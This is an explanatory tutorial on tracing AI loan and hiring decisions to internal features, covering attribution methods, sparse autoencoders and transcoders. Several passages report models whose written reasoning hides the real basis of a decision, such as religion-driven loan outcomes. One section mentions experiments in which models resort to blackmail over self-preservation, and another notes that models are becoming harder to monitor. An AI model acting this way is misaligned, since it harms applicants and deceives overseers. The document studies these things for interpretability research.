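# Tracing a Model's Approval Decision to Its Internal Features, and How Far to Trust the Trace

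## What a trace of a decision shows and what it leaves open

Tracing a decision means working out which internal parts of a neural network produced a particular output, and how much each contributed. The output may be the word "approve" at the end of a loan application, a recommendation to interview a job candidate, or one model's judgement that another model's answer is good enough to send. Tracing is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that relates what happens inside a network to its behaviour. A lender might want a trace to find out whether applicants' names affect its approvals, and a rejected applicant might want one as an explanation for the rejection.

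Tracing a decision to internal features can produce a provenance trace or a causal account. A provenance trace is a list or graph of features, each assigned a share of the decision under a given method of accounting. A causal account describes how the decision would change if named features took other values. It relies on interventions, in which researchers alter a value inside the running model and observe the output. Readers can easily mistake a provenance trace for a causal account, but the two can disagree even in a model with three features and a one-line formula.

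### Why the model's own reasons are not enough

The easiest way to learn why a language model approved an application is to ask it. Many models also write a chain of thought, which is step-by-step reasoning that comes before the answer. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the decision this reasoning mentions. They gave seven models loan, hiring and university admission files. For each factor under test, another language model wrote two versions of the same file, one that emphasized the factor and one that downplayed or removed it. The researchers counted the files on which the decision flipped, then checked whether the written reasoning cited the factor.

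Changing the applicant's religious affiliation across 2,500 synthetic loan applications moved the approval rate of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 by 3.7 percentage points in favour of minority religions. Where the decision flipped, only 12.4% of responses cited religion in their reasoning. One pair of applications had identical finances and differed only in a single sentence about religion. The model rejected one, describing the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern, and approved the other, describing the same ratio as outweighed by creditworthiness.

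The average effect is small, and the rewritten files may differ in more than the intended factor. A quality check removed 42% of the candidate factors, partly for this reason. Still, someone reading the rejection letter would not have learned that religion could affect the decision. The experiment shows that changing a particular sentence in the input changes some decisions, but not how the model produces that change internally. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that finding the internal pathway would require more than studying the model from the outside.

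Sometimes internal analysis directly contradicts the method a model says it used. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) discusses a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, added 36 and 59. The model said it used the schoolbook procedure of adding digits and carrying the one. Internal analysis found that it also used features that behave like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. The paper recommends continuing to use written reasoning for communication and monitoring, but treating it as an explanation only after separate verification.

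### From tokens to a decision margin

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces one token at a time. Suppose the prompt contains a loan file and ends with an instruction to answer "approve" or "deny". The next token the model produces is then its decision.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between token positions. It consists of several attention heads. For each position, a head computes weights over the positions available to it, then brings in a mixture of their contents according to those weights. An income figure near the top of the file can therefore affect the vector at the end, where the answer appears. The second part, the MLP (multilayer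 perceptron), works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The MLP's neurons are the numbers that come out of the nonlinear function.

Neither part overwrites the vector. Each one adds its output to it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, slightly simplified, the stream after layer i is

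rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

where aᵢ is the attention output, mᵢ is the MLP output and r₀ is the vector the token started with. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the last position into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable token. The decision margin is the logit for "approve" minus the logit for "deny", so a positive margin means approval.

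Tracing is feasible because the final vector is a running sum and the last matrix is linear, so the margin splits into one contribution from each component. The model also rescales the vector along the way, but for a single fixed input this is close to multiplying everything by a constant, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Each layer computes its contribution from what earlier layers have already added, so deleting an early term changes the later ones too. The sum is therefore exact for the run that took place, but it is a poor way to predict a run in which something is different.

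The trace also covers only one token. If a model writes two pages of reasoning and then "deny", the margin at the last position reflects only the final step, and much of the decision may have happened earlier in the reasoning. The same survey lists behaviour that unfolds over many tokens as a remaining difficulty for most methods that trace internal pathways.

### Features and the trouble with neurons

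A trace describes a decision in terms of units called features. A feature is something inside the model with a measurable activation, which researchers take to stand for a property of the input or output. The simplest candidate is a single neuron. If one neuron were strongly active on the word "blue" and near zero everywhere else, and if changing its activation made the model's output more or less blue-related, it would be fair to call it the "blue" neuron.

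Most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things with no obvious connection, so a reader may learn very little from a trace entry such as "neuron 4,012 contributed 0.8". A common explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept spreads over many neurons and each neuron takes part in many concepts. In their survey, Barez and colleagues call this a hypothesis, because other research has found polysemantic neurons even where features do not outnumber neurons. Because single neurons are hard to interpret, many researchers trace with dictionary features instead, which are units that a second network learns from the model's activations. But the case against raw neurons is weaker than it looked, since Arora and colleagues found that about a hundred MLP neurons were enough to control whether a model chose a singular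 or plural verb.

Whatever the unit, its label is an interpretation. Someone looked at the texts on which the feature is active and wrote "good credit score" beside it. The survey's formal definition requires a feature to be causally relevant to the concept as well as predictive of it. Much everyday usage is looser, which is safer when asking whether a feature matters to a decision, because it does not settle the question by definition.

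### How the methods developed

Early explanations of deep networks focused on the input. Saliency maps, which date from around 2014 in their modern form, use gradients to estimate how sensitive a prediction is to each pixel or word, but they don't show what happens inside the network, and some proved insensitive to the model's own parameters. According to *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), work on the network's internals gathered pace in 2020 with *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020). After "The nurse said that", the model in that study gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%; with "man" in place of "nurse", the figures were 2.4% and 31.5%. The researchers then kept the nurse sentence but gave one neuron or attention head the value it had taken on the man sentence, so that any shift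 in the pronoun probabilities measured the effect passing through that component. Copying a value from one run into another became a standard tool, known as activation patching or interchange. In 2024, Samuel Marks and colleagues combined causal scoring with dictionary features to produce sparse feature circuits, small graphs of learned features that affect a behaviour. Attribution graphs followed in March 2025 with *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which mapped how the tokens and features of a single prompt affect one another and the output inside a more readable stand-in for the model. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, reported satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts tried, and treated each graph as a hypothesis to test by intervention. Interest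 has continued to shift toward intervention. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of six years of one workshop on trustworthy language processing, counts eleven explainability papers in 2026 against two the year before, and describes the new ones as examining what happens when someone intervenes on a component.

### The toy approver

An invented model makes the difference between a trace and a causal account easy to check by hand. The toy approver has three features. Feature s is active when the applicant has a good credit score, d when the applicant has low debt, and n responds to a cue in the applicant's name. Its decision margin is

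M = 2·min(s + d, 2) − 3 − 4·max(0, n − 2)

The first term rewards signs of creditworthiness until s + d reaches 2, after which more evidence adds nothing. The −3 tilts the model towards denial when there is no evidence either way. The last term penalises the name cue only when n is above 2. On ordinary applications n lies between 0 and 1, so the penalty never applies.

An approved applicant with s = 2, d = 2 and n = 0.5 has a margin of +1, while a second applicant with s = 0, d = 0 and n = 0.5 has a margin of −3. This gap of 4, the natural contrast, arises without any edits and is the quantity a trace has to divide up.

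| Case | s | d | n | M | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved applicant | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | +1 | approve |
| Comparison applicant | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −3 | deny |
| Approved, s set to 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | +1 | approve |
| Approved, d set to 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | +1 | approve |
| Approved, s and d set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −3 | deny |
| Comparison, s set to 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | +1 | approve |
| Approved, n set to 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | +1 | approve |
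| Approved, n set to 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | −3 | deny |

### When "contributed" and "would have changed the outcome" come apart

It is reasonable to attribute 2 of the 4 points to the credit score, s, 2 to d, and none to n. The formula treats s and d identically and both went from 0 to 2, while n is the same in both cases. This accounting is a provenance trace. It contains no false claims, and its shares add up to the natural contrast.

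If s is set to 0 for the approved applicant, the margin stays at +1, because low debt alone is enough to reach the cap. A reader who used the trace as a forecast would subtract 2 from the margin, get −1 and wrongly expect a denial. Under this accounting, her credit score contributed to the approval, even though she would still have been approved with a worse one. Other attribution methods give different numbers. Removing features one at a time from the approved applicant assigns 0 to each, and adding s or d on its own to the comparison applicant assigns the full 4 to each. All of these calculations are correct, and they concern one model and one pair of applicants.

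Philosophers call this situation overdetermination. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses the standard example, from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and it shatters. The bottle would have shattered if only one of them had thrown, yet it would be odd to conclude that neither rock broke it. Mueller also describes a neural version that closely resembles the toy approver. Two neurons each push a third close to its maximum activation, so removing just one of them has little effect, and a search that removes one component at a time misses both.

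It is less clear how often this happens in real models. Redundancy is common in trained networks, and researchers have found backup components that take over when they disable the main one. But in 2024 Mueller knew of no documented case in a large language model of several components that were all active at once and each sufficient on its own. He expected that overlapping causes would usually add up, so each would have some measurable effect. The toy approver's hard cap is therefore an extreme case. With a softer ceiling, the trace would still overstate the effect of removing s, but by less.

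Attribution methods can also assign a share of responsibility to a factor that played no part in the decision. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank that checks credit scores only for men and rejects everyone else. Alice, who has bad credit, is rejected because of her gender, since the bank never checks her score. SHAP, a widely used method for dividing a prediction among its inputs, tends to split responsibility about evenly between gender and credit. Changing one factor at a time to see whether the outcome changes also fails, because it identifies neither factor as a cause. A man with Alice's score would have failed the check, and a woman with a better score would still have been rejected.

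From the outside, the bank's policy treats gender and credit symmetrically, because an applicant must be male and have good credit. Only the order of the bank's internal steps distinguishes the two factors. Urbaniak and colleagues reach the intuitive verdict by holding fixed the fact that Alice never failed a credit check and then changing her gender, which gets the loan approved. This is a good argument for looking at internal steps, but it also shows that we have to include them in an intervention before we can use them to judge causes.

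Even if every link in a longer trace is real, the last step may not depend on the first. Mueller gives another of Hall's examples, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. Surviving depended on ducking, and ducking depended on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, a name cue might raise a feature that favours approval while lowering the margin by another route. A trace could then show real links from the name to the feature and from the feature to the decision, even though changing the name might not change the decision.

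### Four claims about a feature

"This feature is behind the approval" can mean at least four things. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, separate them as association, control, sufficiency and use, and the toy approver has an example of each:

- The feature tracks a property: s is 2 for applicants with good credit and 0 for the rest.
- Pushing the feature changes the decision: raising n to 3 takes the approved applicant from +1 to −3.
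- The feature's natural value suffices for the decision: copying s = 2 into the comparison applicant's run lifts the margin from −3 to +1.
- The model uses the feature: for an applicant with s = 2 and d = 0, who gets approval at +1, setting s to 0 brings the margin down to −3.

Feature n meets the first two descriptions. It follows the name cue, and a large enough push on it turns approvals into denials. But no applicant within the natural range ever lost a point because of n, so a researcher who stopped at these two findings could overstate the result by reporting that the model discriminates by name. It would also go too far to report that names can never matter, because the natural range covers only the applications seen so far. An unusual name that drove n above 2 would set off the penalty.

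Feature s is harder to classify. It is enough by itself for approval, and the high-debt applicant's approval depends on it entirely, but removing it from the applicant with s = 2 and d = 2 has no effect. Whether the model "uses" s therefore depends on the applicant and the edit.

Real models contain features that behave much like n. Che and Li re-examined a published feature in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, that is active on names of people, films, cities and songs the model has no facts about. How strongly this feature appears to produce the model's "I don't know" depends on how it is edited. Steering, which here meant adding a large multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations, raised the share of questions the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%. Che and Li then edited the feature only at the last token of the name. Setting it near the top of its natural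 range changed the rate by 1.5 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. Setting it above any value that ordinary inputs had produced changed the rate by 12 points.

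## Stating the decision as a number and choosing the comparison case

Che and Li report their results for the unknown-name feature as changes in the share of questions the model declined to answer. A single loan decision has no such rate, but an analyst can describe it by its decision margin, the probability of approval, or the outcome alone. An edit can change one of these measures a lot without visibly changing another.

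### Margin, probability and outcome

If "approve" and "deny" are the only possible answers, the margin M fixes the probability of approval:

P(approve) = 1 / (1 + e^(−M))

In the toy approver, the approved applicant's margin of +1 corresponds to a 73% probability of approval, and the comparison applicant's margin of −3 to about 5%. Removing a feature worth 2 points from the approved applicant's margin lowers the probability from 73% to 27%. If a more confident model gave someone a margin of +8, removing the same 2 points would lower the probability only from 99.97% to 99.75%. At +8 the probability has saturated, meaning it is so close to its limit that even a large change in the margin barely moves it. An analyst who ranked features by their effect on the probability would wrongly conclude that almost nothing mattered to this approval.

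Recording only the outcome loses even more information. A fall in the margin from +8 to +0.5 leaves the approval in place, while a fall from +0.1 to −0.1 reverses it. Whether a feature flips a decision therefore depends partly on how close the applicant was to the threshold. Applicants still care about the decision itself, so the results should report flips alongside the margin.

The margin rises by the same amount whether the logit for "approve" goes up or the logit for "deny" goes down, so it doesn't show which one changed. It also ignores every other token. An edit might make the model start its answer with "Unfortunately" while the margin still favours approval. Checking the combined probability of "approve" and "deny" detects this.

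For tracing, the margin is usually the best choice because contributions to it add up, unlike contributions to a probability. In a grammar test, Che and Li likewise used the singular verb's logit minus the plural verb's. They also cite earlier findings that conclusions from activation patching can depend on the metric and the replacement values, a problem that also affects circuit scores.

### One word or a free-text reply

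A margin requires a known position where the model chooses between two tokens. Analysts usually create one by telling the model to answer with a single word or letter. A free-text rejection has no such position. In a reply that begins "After reviewing your file, we are unable to", the decision is settled by the word "unable", and possibly earlier.

The alternative is to label whole replies. For their "I don't know" experiments, Che and Li had a language model sort responses into six categories, four of which counted as declining to answer. They compared its labels with those of two people on 574 responses. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on responses that declined and on those that did not, was 0.94. Errors at that rate could distort an effect of one or two percentage points if the labeller made more of them in one condition than the other. Unlike a margin, a label also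 can't be split into additive contributions from the model's components.

Forcing a one-word answer makes the decision easier to trace, but it may change the decision. A model that would normally write a paragraph of reasoning first has to answer without it. Before using a trace of the one-word answer to explain the letters a lender sends out, the analyst should check that both formats give the same decisions on the same files.

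### Approved rather than what?

A trace explains a difference, so it needs a contrast at the output, here "approve" rather than "deny", and another at the input. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses an output contrast to score prompt tokens in diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it from left to right. Each token's score is its support for the correct option minus its support for the incorrect one. In a loan file, the words "loan application" might raise the logits for "approve" and "deny" equally, and the subtraction would cancel their effect. However, when a model got a multi-step question wrong, the scores still fell on the relevant facts rather than on distractors, so they did not reveal what had gone wrong.

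The choice of comparison case, or input contrast, can completely change the ranking of features. The table shows how features contribute to the toy approver's approval of one applicant (s = 2, d = 2, n = 0.5, margin +1) relative to five comparison cases. Where s and d are interchangeable, we split the attribution equally between them. We assume that half of all applicants have good credit and, independently, half have low debt.

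| Comparison case | s | d | n | M | Share for s | Share for d | Share for n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every feature at zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Average of all applicants | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same file, bad credit | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Denied: bad credit, high debt | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Denied: unusual name | 2 | 2 | 3 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

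A zero baseline measures how much the active features add compared with having none active. In this model, zero means bad credit and high debt, so the baseline is not neutral. In a real network, setting every feature to zero may produce a state that no application would cause.

Comparing this applicant with the dataset average is meant to show what sets them apart from a typical applicant. Here the average has half a good credit score and half a low debt, which no real applicant has. The model would approve this average applicant with a margin of +1, leaving no difference to explain, even though it denies a quarter of real applicants and the average margin across applicants is 0.

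A matched pair tests whether one fact mattered to one applicant. Here the fact is credit, which makes no difference for this applicant but would decide the outcome for one with high debt. Matched pairs come closest to answering a causal question, but they are hard to construct. Che and Li could build sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, whereas a loan file with a different income may also need a different job title to be believable.

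A rejected person is likely to ask why someone else got the loan, and comparing with a real denied applicant answers that question. Both files are real, but they usually differ in many ways, so the choice of denied applicant can determine the answer. In the last two rows of the table, which both use denied applicants, one comparison attributes the approval to credit and debt, and the other attributes it entirely to the name cue. An analyst who picks the denied applicant after seeing the traces could support either explanation. Setting a rule in advance, such as using the most similar denied file, prevents this.

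Two of the five comparisons have a natural contrast of zero. A zero contrast can mean that nothing relevant differs or that several effects cancel. Either way, it makes no sense to report a feature's share as a percentage of the contrast. Che and Li ran their tests only when the 95% interval for the natural contrast excluded zero.

Comparison cases also help reveal features that matter because they stayed inactive. An approval may have depended on a "high risk" feature staying off, but an ordinary attribution graph shows only active features. Ameisen and colleagues faced this problem with features that promote "can't answer" responses, which familiar names suppress. They found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an unknown "Michael Batkin" and examining features active on at least one of the two.

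### One decision or a policy over many

An applicant wants to know about her own file, while a regulator may want to know how the lender treats applicants in general. Averaging many individual explanations doesn't always answer the regulator's question. In the toy approver, good credit is worth either 0 or 4 points, depending on the applicant's debt. The average effect is 2, although no applicant gets 2 points. If a factor helped some applicants and hurt others equally, its average effect would be zero, and it would seem not to matter. A study of a policy therefore needs a defined group of applicants and should report the spread of effects as well as the mean.

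Single-decision graphs can also be hard to combine, because the model may use different features for what looks like the same step. Ameisen and colleagues took twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. They also examined global weights, the connections between features that stay the same for every prompt. These were readable for two-digit addition once the researchers kept only features active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition prompts, but they found them mostly difficult to understand elsewhere.

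### When the trace explains only the letter

Ameisen and colleagues give a clear example of how the choice of output can spoil a trace. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answered "(B)", and they built an attribution graph for the token "B".

The main feature in the graph responds to tokens following "(b)" and was active on the correct answer. The graph also had a direct path from the "B" in the question and a feature that promotes saying "B". These show that the model answered "B" because the answer was next to a "B", but they don't explain how the model picked out 1945.

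The graph missed the important step because the method holds attention patterns fixed. The graph records what information an attention head brought to the final position, but not why the head attended to the positions it did. For this question, the decision depended mostly on the attention pattern.

The researchers manually found three features that appear to be active on the correct answers to multiple-choice questions. Interventions showed that these features played a crucial role. The researchers suspect that the features affect where the model attends when it produces the letter, but they describe much of the mechanism as conjecture. To explain the direct paths from "B", they suggest that the model may instead attach a shared internal tag to "B" and "1945" and use it to find the letter.

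The same problem can arise when a prompt says "A = approve, B = deny", a format that at least one study of mortgage approvals uses. Unless the tracing method also explains attention, the graph may show the model retrieving the letter for approval but leave out its assessment of the applicant. Asking for the words "approve" and "deny" removes one step, but the model can still copy those words from the instructions. The analyst can check for this problem by swapping the letters and tracing again. Features tied to the decision should stay with approval, while features tied to the letter should follow the letter. The analyst can also trace back from an internal feature that marks the favoured option, like the three "correct answer" features, instead of from the letter.

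### Decisions that follow written reasoning

Written reasoning creates a similar but larger problem, because a trace of the final "deny" may show little more than the model repeating a conclusion it has already written. The analyst has to trace an earlier token or study how the reasoning developed.

The choice of token matters even within one step of reasoning. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025) calls it "a critical methodological decision" and compares attribution graphs built at the last token before a step with graphs built at the step's own last token. The paper uses the later position by default and suggests that signs of a faulty computation are most complete there, after the step has finished. For a loan decision, the earlier position would be better for investigating what led the model to mention the applicant's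 debt at all.

Another approach is to measure how the written steps depend on one another. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) presents AttriCoT, which divides the reasoning into units and estimates how the probability of each unit depends on the earlier ones. The paper reports that, on five datasets and four reasoning models, AttriCoT's scores matched model behaviour better than those of alternative methods. By default, AttriCoT removes one unit at a time and fits linear equations to the results. If a model gives two reasons that are each enough for a denial, removing either may change nothing, as with s and d in the toy approver.

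Both approaches start from one piece of reasoning, but the model might have written something else on another run. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, argue that a single sample is not enough to support causal claims. They keep the text up to a chosen sentence, have the model regenerate the rest many times, and compare how often each answer appears. Because a removed idea often reappears in the regenerated text, they also measure the effect in runs where it never does.

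In scenarios where models resort to blackmail, sentences about self-preservation had almost no effect on the final choice by this measure, even though they read like a motive. Handwritten sentences inserted to discourage blackmail also had effects close to zero, but sentences with similar meanings had much larger effects when they came from resampling the model at that point.

Macar and colleagues then looked at influences that a model's reasoning never mentions. They told a model that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer, and collected reasoning that reached that answer without citing the professor. They pasted longer and longer portions of this reasoning into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 answers at each point. The rate of the hinted answer usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. A trace of one carefully chosen token would probably miss an influence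 spread across many sentences.

Their hiring experiment is closer to a loan decision. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, decided whether to interview candidates for a mid-level IT job, with names suggesting different genders and ethnicities on otherwise identical résumés. Resampling needs answers that vary, so the researchers used eight prompts on which the model answered yes 46.3% of the time on average. For each résumé and name, they generated 500 pieces of reasoning, resampled once from every sentence, and grouped similar sentences. They measured a group's effect as the average change in the chance of a yes after the model wrote a sentence from that group. Sentences calling the candidate overqualified strongly reduced the chance of a yes. Remarks about skills unrelated to the job, such as speaking Spanish, often reduced it too. Models almost never mention ethnicity or gender in such reasoning,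 but Macar and colleagues found that the names changed what the model wrote, and that these changes help explain the bias. The experiment traces part of a name's influence to the text but doesn't identify which internal features changed the text.

### Comparing the trace with the stated reasons

*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, May 2026) directly compares internal traces with written reasoning. It tries to detect reasoning that does not reflect how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, reached its answer. Tracing every token would have taken too much computation, so the researchers selected a few from each sentence. They discarded tokens the model had been nearly certain to write, replaced each remaining token, and had the model finish the sentence again. They gave a token a high score if replacing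 it changed the sentence's meaning or the model's later predictions. They then traced back from the last selected token in each sentence, counting only features at the selected positions.

A second network compressed each sentence's attribution graph into a vector. The researchers represented the stated reasoning by averaging the model's activations at layer 15 over each sentence. They linked the sentences into two graphs, one internal and one for the stated reasoning, and measured how well the two could be matched in content and connections. They treated a large distance between the graphs as a sign of unfaithful reasoning.

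On four sets of questions, the method agreed with human labels 69% to 78% of the time. A language model judging the reasoning with a detailed rubric agreed with them 53% to 74% of the time. The gain was largest on factual questions, from 61.1% to 78.0%, and smallest on algebra problems, from 73.7% to 77.0%. Selecting tokens also cut peak memory use by about half compared with a method that traced every token and ran out of memory on two of the four sets.

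These results are weaker evidence about the model's internal process than they may appear. Both graphs are internal, because the stated side of the comparison consists of the model's own activations while it processes the text. Shen and colleagues trained the detector on human labels for reasoning that looked invented after the fact or whose steps did not properly connect, but no one had independently established how the model reached each answer. The detector may help in choosing which decisions to examine, but a high score does not identify the feature behind a denial.

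Written reasoning may also cover less of the work as models improve. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, add that some are weakening faster than they expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models in the tests was about 6 minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to base models that predict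 text better and to some changes in architecture.

A loan decision is probably easier than a 40-minute maths problem, so a capable model may decide before it writes anything. If so, resampling the text will reveal little about how it decided. Tracing the first token of a one-word answer becomes more informative, because the trace can cover everything the model computed while reading the file.

### What to fix before tracing

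Che and Li settled their features, edits and measures on one set of data before confirming the results on another. For a decision trace, the choices to write down beforehand are:

- The exact prompt and answer format, including a version with any letters swapped.
- The output measure, and how often the model gives an answer outside the permitted ones.
- The token to trace, and whether to keep any written reasoning fixed or resample it.
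- The comparison case, the rule for choosing it, and the size of the natural contrast.
- Whether the claim is about one applicant or a policy, and for a policy, which applicants it covers.

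## Choosing the internal units to trace

The analyst also has to choose which internal units will receive shares of the decision margin. These units can be the model's own neurons, the features of a dictionary trained on its activations, or a single direction picked in advance. The choice limits what a trace can contain. For example, if no unit corresponds to the applicant's name, no scoring method can assign the name a share.

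### Neurons and single directions

Neurons cost nothing to obtain, because the model already computes them. The matrix that turns their activations into the MLP's output is the down-projection.

In Llama and many other current models, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) treats the two signs as separate features, because strongly positive and strongly negative activations respond to different patterns in the input.

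A single direction is nearly as cheap. To get one for credit history, the analyst runs the model on files with good and bad credit, records the residual stream x at one layer and token, and subtracts the averages:

v = (mean of x over good-credit files) − (mean of x over bad-credit files)

The direction's activation on a new file is the dot product v · x. If the good-credit applicants in the sample also earn more, v will partly measure income. The method also finds only properties the analyst thought to look for. When the property is known, though, it is hard to do better than using labelled examples. Shabalin and Piotrowski cite earlier work in which learned dictionaries did no better than ordinary logistic regression on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks.

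### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Dictionaries are meant for more open-ended searches. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, describe one polysemantic neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate such mixtures. It is a small network that rewrites a vector x from inside the model as a combination of a few features out of a very large set:

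z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. It gives every feature an activation, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The second line is the decoder, which multiplies each active feature by its own direction and adds up the results to approximate x. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + α · (sum of the activations in z)

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction and the second penalizes activity, so the network learns to use few features at a time. A larger α makes the activations sparser and the reconstruction less accurate. The activity penalty also pushes activations below their proper values, so a popular variant called TopK drops it and keeps only the K largest activations. Dictionaries typically have between 16,384 and 262,144 features, according to *DECODE* (2026), a paper on diagnosing failures in automated labelling.

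An SAE learns to reproduce the same vector it receives. It might reveal a "late payments" feature before an MLP and a "risky borrower" feature after it, but not how the MLP got from one to the other. A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder, but it takes the MLP's input and learns to reproduce the MLP's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, show why this helps with tracing. At a single token, the direct contribution of feature i in one layer to feature j in a later layer is

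zᵢ · (dᵢ · eⱼ)

where dᵢ is the earlier feature's decoder direction and eⱼ is the later feature's row in the encoder. Only zᵢ depends on the file. The bracket is a fixed connection strength, so the analyst can read it once for all applicants.

This advantage doesn't seem to make the features harder to interpret. Dunefsky and colleagues shuffled 50 transcoder features with 50 SAE features from Pythia-410M, a small open model, and judged them without knowing which was which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. *DifFRACT* (2026) also compares the two methods in an image generator, where transcoders had similar or slightly lower error than SAEs at equal sparsity in all six settings.

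The cross-layer transcoder of Ameisen and colleagues covers the whole model at once. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The reconstructed output at layer ℓ is therefore

ŷ_ℓ = W_1→ℓ a₁ + W_2→ℓ a₂ + … + W_ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

where a₁ holds the activations of the features that read at layer 1, and so on. Training minimizes the reconstruction error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty. The purpose is to shorten traces. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a path of seven steps consisting entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed them into features at layer 1. A shorter path is easier to read, but it can leave out steps that the original model does take.

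Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on one H100, a data-centre GPU. For the 9-billion-parameter version, with 5 million features, they estimate about 3,844 hours. The same transcoder can be used for every decision the model makes, but a lender that retrains its model may have to train the transcoder again.

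| Unit | What it learns to reproduce | What it costs | Main drawback for tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | Nothing, since it is part of the model | No training | Often responds to unrelated things |
| Single direction | Nothing, since the analyst computes it from examples | Labelled files | Covers only the chosen property |
| SAE feature | A vector, from that same vector | One trained network per location | Does not show what an MLP computes |
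| Per-layer transcoder feature | One MLP's output, from its input | One trained network per layer | Repeats the same feature across layers |
| Cross-layer transcoder feature | All MLP outputs, from the residual stream at the same and earlier layers | One very large trained network | May skip steps the model takes |

### How much the dictionaries miss

Ameisen and colleagues' largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. Its reconstruction error was about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a dictionary of 30 million features with 235 active per token had a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

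They also ran the 18-layer model with the transcoder's output in place of every MLP's. This replacement model chose the same top token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident, so 50% is not the rate for ordinary text, but it is still low for studying the replacement instead of the original. Attribution graphs avoid the mismatch by adding back the difference between the MLP and transcoder outputs as error nodes, which have no interpretation.

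The same reconstruction error can change the decision for one applicant and not for another, and an average error over millions of tokens does not show this. Suppose a dictionary reconstructs the toy approver's credit feature as s = 1.4 when the true value is 2. An applicant with low debt keeps a margin of +1, because s + d is still above the cap. For an applicant with d = 0, the margin falls from +1 to 2 × 1.4 − 3 = −0.2, and the approval becomes a denial.

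Newer work also suggests that reconstruction error is a poor measure of what affects the output. In Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each layer and set the rest to zero. As Ameisen and colleagues had found, this did badly on both reconstruction and matching the model's predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained one linear map per layer to correct the MLP output. With that correction, the neurons matched the original model's predictions better than transcoders did, although their reconstruction error was still much higher. Part of what a transcoder is trained to reproduce therefore has little effect on the model's predictions.

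### Two hundred neurons and a verb

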